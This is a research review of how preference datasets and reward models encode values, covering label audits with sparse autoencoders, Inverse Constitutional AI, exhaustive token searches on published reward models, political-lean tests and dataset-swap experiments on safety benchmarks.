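To find the measurable preferences, the researchers compute an embedding of each answer in a pair and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes its input with only a few active features, then compresses this difference. Each dataset gets 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller version of GPT-5 applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers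 keep the feature only if the model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. None of these steps uses the preference labels, so a developer could run them before paying anyone to annotate.

The researchers studied seven datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but not UltraFeedback or HelpSteer. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

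PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, are useful to compare because both gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its answers independently from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For example, one answer about abortion or religion may give substantial information while another declines to answer. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers to each prompt and instructed it to express diverse values. These answers are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, such as whether they discuss the environment or social justice, or whether they are optimistic or critical.

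Responses from one model that had been told to vary its values differed more in content than responses from 21 models that had not been told to. Movva and colleagues think the sampling method probably explains this. The participants and their prompts also differed between the datasets, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who created Community Alignment, argue in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that this is a general problem. Candidate answers in existing datasets may vary too little to measure important differences in values around the world. Recruiting annotators from more countries would not fix this, because people who disagree about religion or tradition would still be choosing between answers that agree. (Milli worked on both papers, so they are not entirely independent.)

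The same reasoning helps to explain the small gaps that Bhatia and colleagues found. Neither the use of closely related Anthropic models in HH-RLHF nor the principles given to UltraFeedback's models would make the answers differ much on immigration.

### What the labels reward

Movva and colleagues identify the expressed preferences using a logistic regression that predicts the label from each feature while holding the difference in length between the two answers fixed. They report the difference in an answer's predicted win rate between having more of the feature than its rival and having less. The table shows features related to safety or contested values. LMArena is a website where users vote between answers from different models.

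| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives substantial information about abortion | +11 | 4% |
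| PRISM | Keeps a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The datasets conflict most clearly over harmful requests. The labels in HH-RLHF favour refusing them, but refusal is the feature that LMArena's users disfavour most. To check whether those refusals were needlessly cautious, the researchers read the pairs in which the feature was strongest. The refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, the other answer was often unsafe, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. The preference for sexual content persisted after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of being refused does not fully explain it.

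Mixing the two datasets would train the reward model on contradictory preferences about similar requests. The result might depend on which dataset supplied more of the relevant pairs, or the reward model might learn to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

Bhatia and colleagues cite this audit as further evidence that chosen and rejected answers have similar values. In HH-RLHF, that may hold for political topics such as immigration or abortion, but not for the treatment of harmful requests, where the dataset can still contain a clear preference about safety.

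PRISM's annotators disliked it when the model gave definite opinions, and disliked it even more when it declined to give any. They preferred balanced answers that engaged with the topic. The stance measurement would probably count both these answers and refusals as neutral, so it would miss one of the strongest preferences about political conversation in PRISM.

Each dataset has its own set of features, so to compare them directly, the researchers had a GPT-5 model assess 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for 12 general features. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harms raised the win rate on Reddit but lowered it in Community Alignment. The choice of dataset therefore changes which features are preferred, but the reason can't be identified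 from this comparison because the prompts, answers and judges all differed.

### Why a predictive feature may not be the reason for a choice

The largest effect in the table is in Community Alignment, where answers that emphasise sustainability lose far more often than they win. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Someone who asks for travel tips, for example, may not want advice about the environment. Political hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left.

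Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that the options people choose between usually differ in many ways, so it is unclear which difference led to a choice. Movva and colleagues control for length but not for every other property that might accompany a feature. They say their features may not have caused the labels, but that a model can learn them either way. A reward model trained on Community Alignment might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about climate policy, much as the model in the rent-control example rewarded a stance that nobody had judged.

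Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation, however, because annotators differed in how they judged answers that emphasised sustainability. The average estimated coefficient was −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across annotators. If the coefficients are normally distributed, as the researchers' model assumes, about 10% of annotators favoured these answers. The effect also varied significantly with annotators' politics and country. So the label partly depends on who the annotators were, even if most of them marked these answers down for being off topic.

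Movva and colleagues also measure how well the features predict the labels, using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On LMArena, their short list of features reaches 0.700 and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data reaches 0.716, so the features account for nearly all of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF, the figures are 0.587 and 0.789, so the features account for only 30% of the improvement. The rest could partly reflect values that the audit missed.

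Part of the problem is that the features describe answers without their prompts. Whether a refusal is good depends on what the user asked for, and a feature that means "refuses" in every context averages over the good and bad cases. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the researchers predicted labels directly from embeddings. Including interactions between prompt and answer raised the score from 0.647 to 0.674, but most of the gap between the original score and the reward model's remains unexplained.

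Other checks support the features as descriptions of the comparisons. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote why they preferred an answer, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. On HH-RLHF, the method found similar features when the researchers changed the random seed or the embedding model. Three outside researchers rated all 47 of the features they examined as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

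But language models did much of the checking. GPT-5 named the features, a smaller GPT-5 model tested the names, and GPT-5 then judged whether the names matched the annotators' explanations. If these models share a tendency to see one political position as neutral, agreement between them won't reveal it. Bhatia and colleagues rely on GPT-4o in a similar way, although their comparison with Gemini at least brings in a model from another company. Human labellers don't remove the problem either. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their list of values is mainly Western.

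### Turning the labels back into principles

An auditor can also ask which written rules would reproduce the labels. Constitutional AI is a technique in which a language model judges answers according to a list of principles, known as a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse the process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Given a set of labelled pairs, they search for a constitution c of at most n principles that makes a language model's judgements agree with the original labels as often as possible:

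maximise agreement(original labels, model's labels using c), with at most n principles in c

Their algorithm shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair in the dataset, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that don't improve agreement, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and returns the top n.

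Findeis and colleagues first tried this on small artificial datasets with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the resulting constitutions often came close to those rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. With the original labels, GPT-4o matched people's choices about as often without a constitution as with one. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the principles describe the annotators, because GPT-4o may make the same choices without relying on the principles.

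Reversing all the labels makes a harder test. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels only 27% of the time. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed on 66% of 65 new ones. In a repeat on the full dataset, with half used for training and half for testing, the constitution raised agreement from 34% to 61%. The principles must have conveyed information about the labels, since they led the model to choose against its usual preferences. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing with the same principles, so a poor result may mean that the judge failed to follow the constitution, not that the constitution was wrong.

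The researchers also describe a constitution as a lossy and non-unique summary, because different lists of principles can reproduce the same labels. By default, the algorithm removes principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, to avoid overly specific rules. This could hide value-related preferences, which are often concentrated in a small part of a dataset. For example, HH-RLHF's preference about violent and illegal requests concerns 9% of pairs, and PRISM's preference about abortion concerns only 4%.

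Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features or principles from each on five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The principles also missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers. But when the researchers put both sets into the same regression, 21 of the principles still helped predict the labels, and on PKU-SafeRLHF eight principles did so, compared with four features. Each method therefore finds preferences that the other misses, and an audit may find no political preference only because its method is poor at detecting one.

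### From the labels to the reward model

An audit of labels describes what a reward model could learn, and some researchers have also checked what it does learn. In *SEAL*, Revel and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called feature imprint. They label the answers in HH-RLHF for features that developers want to reward and for others that should not matter, then use regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a reward model's score.

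The regression resembles the one in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, but it predicts scores instead of labels. Scores can reflect the base model as well as the people and procedures behind the labels. If a feature predicts the scores but not the labels, the reward model may have inherited the preference from the base model or generalised it from something else. Feature imprint alone can't distinguish these possibilities. As with the other regressions, an effect attributed to one feature may also come from another that usually accompanies it.

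Changing the labels and retraining gives stronger evidence. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on LMArena and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public test set. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then took the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained the model again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, while performance on the other parts of the test did not change significantly.

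The base model, prompts and answers were the same both times, so the labels on those pairs must account for the improvement. The two LMArena releases the researchers used contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so 1,000 is a very small share. A preference can therefore strongly affect a reward model even if it would barely change an average over the whole dataset. The retrained model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and its remaining errors could come from other LMArena labels or from the base model.

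## Comparisons of published reward models

Swapping labels and retraining a reward model requires access to the training data and a fair amount of computing power. It is much easier to download published reward models and give them all the same test. Researchers can compare many models this way, including ones that developers already use, but they cannot control how the models were trained.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

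Each language model reads and writes text using a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testing every token as an answer therefore finds a reward model's highest-scoring one-token answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the tokens by score. This method, exhaustive token search, takes about 128,000 scores for a reward model built from Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built from Gemma. Two-token answers would take more than 16 billion scores for Llama 3, so the method is practical only for very short answers.

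Most tokens aren't sensible answers, as the vocabularies include code fragments, emoji and parts of words from many languages. But testing them all means researchers don't have to guess in advance which answers a model might score highly. For example, one Gemma-based model's top answers included "sonder", which researchers would probably not have thought to test. The word was coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

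The comparison covers ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six of them by developers who publish under usernames. The table gives each model's size in billions of parameters and, in brackets, its leaderboard rank in January 2025.

| Developer | Built from Gemma 2 | Built from Llama 3, 3.1 or 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 27 (3rd), 27 (5th) | 8 (10th) |
| nicolinho | 27 (2nd) | 8 (11th) |
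| Ray2333 | 2 (31st) | 8 (17th), 3 (19th) |
| LxzGordon | none | 8 (12th) |
| RLHFlow | none | 8 (20th) |

The raw scores of different models can't be compared. The average token scored −30.4 with one Skywork model and 16.6 with one of nicolinho's, so Christian and colleagues compared the order in which models ranked the tokens. They used Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the models agreed to some extent, but the researchers found a lot of variation for models with such similar purposes.

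### "Love" and "freedom"

The most striking contrast is between two of Ray2333's models. The one built from Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to forms of "love", along with "wonder" and "hope". The one built from Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also high. According to the follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the developer trained both on the same preference data, in which case the data cannot explain the difference.

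The contrast looks less dramatic in the scores themselves. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" in capitals 3.25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference amounts to a 53% preference for "freedom", nearly a tie. The same model gave lower-case "love" only 2.28, so the gap between "LOVE" and "love" was about nine times the gap between "freedom" and "LOVE". The preference was clearer in the Gemma-based model, which gave "LOVE" 4.56. "Freedom" was not among the top tokens, the last of which scored 3.86, so the gap was at least 0.70, which amounts to a preference of at least 67% for "LOVE".

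The two models differed even more in what they ranked last. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, whereas many of the Llama-based model's lowest scores went to broken pieces of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect on the Gemma-based model and training for helpfulness had a stronger effect on the Llama-based one. This seems inconsistent with the later statement that the training data were the same. More likely, the models generalised differently from the same comparisons to odd inputs, since no annotator would have judged a lone code fragment as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

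### How much the base model explains

The researchers also compared all 45 pairs of ten models to test whether models that share a base model rank tokens more alike. They tried to predict how similarly each pair ranked tokens (Kendall's τ) from four things: whether the models had the same base, whether they had the same developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were on the leaderboard. Each of these predicted similarity when used alone. In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues reported that the base model explained just over a quarter of the variance (R² = 0.27).

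That share shrank when all four predictors were in the same regression. Leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the regression's explanatory power, and the base model was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The best-fitting regression kept only leaderboard position and base model and explained 80% of the variance. In it, sharing a base model raised τ by just 0.05, which means about 2.5% more of the token pairs were in the same order. Christian and colleagues still conclude that reward models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from their base models.

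The predictors overlap too much for the regression to settle the matter. Three of the four Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard, and all six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th, so two models with similar ranks usually shared a base model. Size overlaps with both rank and base model, since the Gemma-based models have 2 or 27 billion parameters and the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion. Only seven of the 45 pairs share a developer. The 0.27 is best read as the variance associated with the base model, including whatever else differs between the two groups.

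Another result also suggests that the base model may influence rewards. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones, for all ten models when the question asked for the "best thing ever", for eight when it asked for the "greatest" and for seven when it asked for the "worst". A base model learns how common words are during pretraining, and the researchers suspect that this knowledge affects the rewards. But positive words are also more common in English, and when the researchers controlled for whether a word was positive or negative, the effect remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The result is only weak evidence of the base model's influence, because popular words may also appear more often in chosen answers.

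### Dislikes that the models share

Exhaustive search also showed that the Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" near the bottom of its list, and the Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" near the bottom of its list. Another search looked for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, using an algorithm that swaps tokens to lower the score. "Jews" appeared in its results for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. The researchers ran this second search on only one model.

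Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with people's, using EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and choose which to rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices covering more than 7,000 topics. The average τ between a reward model and the users was 0.29, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. "Black people" was around 200th in the users' ranking and 6,591st on average in the models', while "Sex" was about 70th in the users' and about 2,000th in the models'. The users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, but neither fact seems enough to explain a difference of more than 6,000 places.

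The researchers think the preference data are the cause. If mentions of minority groups occur mostly in conversations where the rejected answer was hateful, a reward model may learn to penalise the mention itself, just as the model in the rent-control example learned to reward a stance that came with detail. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF contains many attacks about race and gender and could easily teach this. There is also some evidence that the dislike is not purely inherited from the underlying language models. The researchers combined the questions about the best and worst thing using the probabilities that Gemma language models give to the same one-word answers, and taboo words did not fall to the bottom as they had with reward models. But this was an informal check of one model family, and the researchers did not remove the suspect comparisons and retrain.

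### Agency, communion and moral foundations

People can read a list of a model's highest-ranked tokens selectively. They might notice "freedom" but overlook "UNITY" and "loyalty", which the same Llama-based model also ranked highly. In the follow-up, instead of relying on their own impressions, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had already compiled and checked against other evidence, such as participants' descriptions of themselves.

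One list covers the "Big Two" dimensions of psychology. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, such as "friends" and "love". The researchers completed the original dictionary's word stems by hand, because an automatic search matched "winter" to the stem of "win". The other list, the second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, sorts words under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has words for virtues and vices, but the researchers used only the virtues.

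They tested the same ten reward models on 263 Big Two words and 2,040 moral words, using 54 prompts, half for something good and half for something bad. The 27 positive prompts combine three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good") with three endings, such as "of all time", and three ways of requesting a single word. This variation makes the results less dependent on any one phrasing, but all 27 prompts are essentially the same question. For each prompt, they calculated each model's median rank for each category of words.

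On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on negative prompts, where Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher as the worst thing ever and Llama-based models ranked communion words higher.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups' averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart and their distributions overlap a good deal. If the ranks followed normal distributions, a result drawn at random from the group with the higher average would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. The top ten tokens of Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models. Llama-based models therefore favour agency only relative to Gemma-based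 ones, and their own top tokens still include more communion words than agency words.

The moral foundations gave a less consistent picture:

| Words | Ranked higher on positive prompts by | Ranked higher on negative prompts by |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
| Fairness | Llama-based models | No significant difference |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |
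| Authority | Llama-based models | Llama-based models |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |

If a model values something, it should rank words for it high when asked for the greatest thing and low when asked for the worst. Only care fits this pattern. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did for both questions, which looks more like a general preference for those words than approval of authority. The 2025 study had already found that reward models don't simply reverse their rankings between the two questions. Some tokens, such as "sonder" and "depends", scored well as both the best and the worst thing, and many others scored badly as both. The evidence for a difference in values is therefore fairly good for agency, communion and care, and weak for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

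Christian and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for many of these differences. But there are only 210 ways to divide ten models into groups of four and six, so a test that shuffled the family labels among whole models could not produce a p-value below about 0.005. The tests must therefore have counted several results from the same model as separate observations. They are strong evidence that these ten models differ across the prompts, but weaker evidence about new Llama-based reward models.

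The researchers also applied the word lists to the complete token scores from 2025, which cover verbs and adjectives as well as nouns. The same differences appeared for agency, communion, authority and sanctity. The researchers considered two prompts too few for a statistical test. Because the analysis used the same ten models, it is a check on the choice of words and not an independent replication.

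### Political statements

Fulay and colleagues scored TwinViews, their set of 13,855 pairs of political statements, with three ordinary reward models and with models they had trained on factual data. All three ordinary models gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones, and this gap was wider in larger models.

| Reward model | Base model | Parameters | Preference data |
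|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa-v3-large | About 0.4 billion | Standard public datasets, not listed individually |
| RAFT | OpenLLaMA | 3 billion | HH-RLHF |
| UltraRM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | UltraFeedback, Reddit posts, summaries and the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF |

The three models all differ in base model, size and training mixture. The larger ones may lean further left because of their size, but chance alone would produce this ordering one time in six. The shared lean is also weaker evidence of a general tendency than it would be if the models were independent, because UltraRM was trained on the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, and the RAFT model was trained on HH-RLHF too, as its name (hh-rlhf-rm-open-llama-3b) shows. Those comparisons could have pushed both models to the left, and something the base models learned from internet text could also have pushed all three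 that way.

The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a statement's score from the reward model, the topic, the political side and the combination of topic and side. Adding the relevant coefficients gives the left-leaning statement an average advantage of about 1.4 points on climate change and animal rights, 0.9 on renewable energy and 0.3 on immigration. Taxation is the only one of the 15 listed topics where the right-leaning statement scores higher, and the difference of about 0.1 points may not be distinguishable from zero, given standard errors of 0.14 and 0.18 on the two coefficients.

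The regression pools three models whose scores may have quite different spreads. It allows each model its own average but not its own scale, so a model with widely spread scores could account for most of a topic's result. Still, if the models were simply rewarding the wording of left-leaning statements, the lean would probably be more even across topics. The variation suggests that subject matter affects the lean, and the researchers think the models may have learned in pretraining how politicised some topics are.

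The wording of the statements remains a concern. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all of them, in batches of 50 pairs. Two of the researchers read samples and found none that were apolitical or had the wrong political leaning. The researchers also had Gemma-2B-instruct, a small language model, classify every statement. On average, it gave left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal but right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. The researchers note that some right-leaning statements express conservative ideas in language more typical of the left.

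The left- and right-leaning statements can also differ in tone. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is a promise that clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one is a complaint that subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". A reward model that favours constructive answers would score the first higher even if it had no preference about energy policy. In another pair, the right-leaning statement is that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values, and a reward model trained to avoid offensive content might penalise it as offensive. These preferences would still push a language model trained with the reward model to the left, so they count as value content. But they would have a different cause from a preference for left-wing policies, and better-matched pairs could help to distinguish the two.

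### Agreement with survey respondents

Elle tested seven reward models on PRISM and on OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from surveys of the American public. On her measure of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, scores for PRISM respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver, a model published by PKU-Alignment, to 0.930 for an OpenAssistant model built from the 7-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Agreement depended much more on the reward model than on the group of people it was compared with.

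Some of the gap between 0.732 and 0.930 could come from differences in the scale of the models' scores rather than in their opinions. The percentages computed from the scores depend on that scale, and a model with widely spread scores puts nearly everything on one option, which seldom resembles a divided public. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the training of each reward model has a large effect on its opinions.

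The ranking of groups by how closely each model matched them was much more stable across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical ranking. It was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), much lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). All seven models tended to match the same income groups and parties better than others, even though they came from different developers and were built on several different base models.

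A common source, such as overlapping preference data or similar pretraining text, could explain this. The test itself might also produce it. If a reward model gives each of a question's four options about 25%, it will match an evenly divided group well and a group that mostly agrees on one answer badly. The groups would then rank in much the same order for any reward model with fairly even percentages, whichever answers it preferred. This explanation fits Elle's finding that people with more extreme political ideologies matched poorly and people who chose "Other" as their party matched well. A simple check would be to shuffle each model's scores among the answer options and repeat the comparison.

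On OpinionQA, the groups whose opinions best matched those of the reward models included people from the American South and people with less formal education. These results seem to conflict with the left-leaning results on TwinViews, even though both studies included UltraRM. The tests may measure different things, since TwinViews compares the scores of two political statements, while OpinionQA covers many subjects and measures how closely a model's whole distribution of answers matches a group's. A claim that a reward model "leans left" should therefore name the test used.

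Elle also used BBQ, a test for stereotypes in which "unknown" is sometimes the correct answer. The Pythia-based OpenAssistant models tended to choose "unknown", while the DeBERTa-based one tended to choose the stereotype, so models from one developer can behave quite differently. Beaver, from Peking University's PKU-Alignment group, never chose "unknown". A model trained only on the helpfulness label in PKU-SafeRLHF might well learn to mark down noncommittal answers. But Beaver also differs from the other models in its base and training method, and the comparison includes no counterpart trained on the harmlessness label.

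### Why the cause remains uncertain

Some published reward models are also related through their training data, which a leaderboard doesn't show. RLHFlow's entry among the ten models is ArmoRM, which supplied the labels for most of the Skywork collection, so Skywork's three models partly learned to imitate it. Ray2333 trained the "love" and "freedom" models on a larger mixture of open datasets and then on the Skywork comparisons. At least half of the ten models share some of their data, so values they have in common may come from a single source. Christian and colleagues complain that poor documentation makes it difficult to trace a model's behaviour to particular choices in its training.

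Shared data can help when comparing base models, because it leaves fewer other differences between them. Skywork, nicolinho and Ray2333 each built reward models from both Gemma and Llama. If the two families differ in the same direction for all three developers, size probably isn't the reason, because the Gemma-based model is larger for Skywork and nicolinho but smaller for Ray2333. Christian and colleagues report averages by family, not by developer, so this comparison would have to be made from their published data.

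The published models offer no equally good evidence about the effect of preference datasets. A clean comparison would need two reward models with the same base, size and training method but unrelated data, and none of these studies identifies such a pair. The results do show that reward models with similar uses and high benchmark scores can differ in moral emphasis, political lean and agreement with the public, so a developer who replaces one with another may change the values that the policy is trained towards. The differences between Gemma- and Llama-based models give strong reason to suspect that the base model matters, and Christian and colleagues followed them up by training their own reward models under identical conditions. The political lean and the low scores for minority groups could come from the data, the base model or both.

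## Experiments that change the dataset and keep the base model

Researchers can make a clean comparison between preference datasets, which published reward models don't provide, by training the same base model on each dataset. Any difference in the results then can't come from the base model, but it could come from any part of the dataset, including the instructions and answers. Most of these experiments measure safety or general accuracy, and few measure political or moral preferences.

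### Safety scores by training dataset

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in 2024. They used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 pairs, and LMSYS Arena, which has about 55,000 votes from the website now called LMArena. They trained reward models on each dataset from four base models: OPT-350M, TinyLlama-1B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. The first three were only pretrained, while the chat model had already gone through RLHF, partly on HH-RLHF.

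The researchers tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which divides its pairs of answers into categories. The Chat pairs contain a good and a bad answer to an ordinary request, and the Reasoning pairs contain correct and incorrect mathematics or code. Most Safety pairs contain a refusal and a compliant answer to an unsafe request.

UltraFeedback gave the best results on Chat, HH-RLHF on Reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on Safety, regardless of how many pairs the researchers used. The Chat and Safety results were similar across base models, though PKU-SafeRLHF's advantage on Safety was larger for the two smallest models. The Reasoning result is less certain because most models were too weak in that category to show clear differences.

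Adding more data often didn't help, and sometimes lowered the scores. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues don't name the test category for this comparison, but it is most likely Safety, where PKU-SafeRLHF led at every size. Nearly all of PKU-SafeRLHF concerns harm, so its pairs resemble the Safety test much more closely than most HH-RLHF pairs do. The researchers also don't say which of PKU-SafeRLHF's labels they used. Its helpfulness and harmlessness labels could teach opposite preferences about refusals, so the Safety result might not hold for a model trained on the helpfulness labels.

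Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) made a similar comparison in *HelpSteer2* with a much larger base model, the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B. They trained one reward model on their new dataset and one on each of three older datasets: the original HelpSteer, HH-RLHF and Open Assistant, which contains answers written by people. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. RewardBench's Chat-Hard category contains pairs in which both answers are fairly good.

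| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

The choice of dataset changed Chat scores by only about 3 points but Safety scores by 36. HH-RLHF gave the best Reasoning results in Shen and colleagues' comparison but is well behind two other datasets in this one, so a dataset's rank depends on what it is compared with.

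The reward model trained on HelpSteer was barely better than guessing on Safety, while the one trained on HelpSteer2 was right 93% of the time. The list of attributes can't explain this gap, because annotators rated the same five in both datasets. Wang and colleagues also based the HelpSteer2 guidelines mainly on the earlier ones, although the guidelines became clearer during the project. The prompts, answers and number of annotators changed much more. HelpSteer consists of business tasks such as summarising documents, with answers from a single 43-billion-parameter model and one annotator per answer. HelpSteer2 mostly uses real ChatGPT users' prompts, with answers from several generations of models and at least three annotators per answer.

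HelpSteer2 is not a safety dataset, however, and its guidelines told annotators to flag unsafe content. Training on it still gave a better Safety score than training on HH-RLHF, which includes tens of thousands of red-teaming comparisons. One possible reason is that many of those comparisons are between two harmful answers, whereas RewardBench tests whether the model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Training on careful ratings of ordinary answers may also help a reward model judge refusals. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

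The training procedure also differed somewhat. The HelpSteer2 reward model learned to predict numerical ratings, which HH-RLHF does not have. Wang and colleagues also trained for one pass over HH-RLHF and Open Assistant but two over HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same base model and preference labels and choosing a suitable learning rate for each version. The Safety scores were 90.5, 93.2 and 94.6. The training procedure could therefore account for a difference of a few points, but probably not for one of 36.

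### When the dataset says little about harm

The dataset seems to matter much less for safety in a newer comparison. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on different parts of their 2025 dataset and on three other datasets. They tested the resulting reward models on RM-Bench because it is harder than RewardBench, where the best models already scored above 95%. They also objected that GPT-4 had decided the correct answers to some of RewardBench's Chat-Hard questions, which could favour reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

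| Training data | RM-Bench Safety |
|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Preference | 94.8 |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics only | 94.3 |
| Skywork-Preference | 94.2 |
| HelpSteer3, languages other than English only | 94.1 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 93.8 |
| HelpSteer3, general requests only | 93.5 |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 89.8 |

HelpSteer3 was filtered to remove potentially unsafe prompts and answers, yet a reward model trained only on its comparisons of answers about science and mathematics scored 94.3 on Safety. A model trained on the Skywork data, which include pairs made specifically to teach refusal, scored no higher.

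The most likely explanation is that the base model already had the preference. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was instruction-tuned, unlike the Llama 3 70B model in the earlier NVIDIA comparison. In the rent-control example, the weight on stance doesn't change if no pair differs in stance. Similarly, a dataset with few comparisons between refusals and harmful answers might leave an inherited preference for refusals mostly intact. But the two NVIDIA comparisons also used different tests and datasets, so they don't show that instruction tuning made the difference.

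The choice of dataset can still matter when the base model is already instruction-tuned. When Shen and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B Chat, the reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF still scored highest on Safety. Some of the other datasets may have pushed the model away from refusals. LMArena's users, for example, strongly preferred answers that complied with harmful requests, so a reward model trained on their votes could lose a preference for refusal that it inherited from its base model.

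For reward models trained from the same instruct model, the choice of data had a much larger effect on style preferences. On RM-Bench's hard questions, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy ranged from 52.2% for the model trained on code to 80.0% for the one trained on languages other than English. Changing the dataset can therefore greatly change a reward model's preference for long answers while preserving its preference for refusals.

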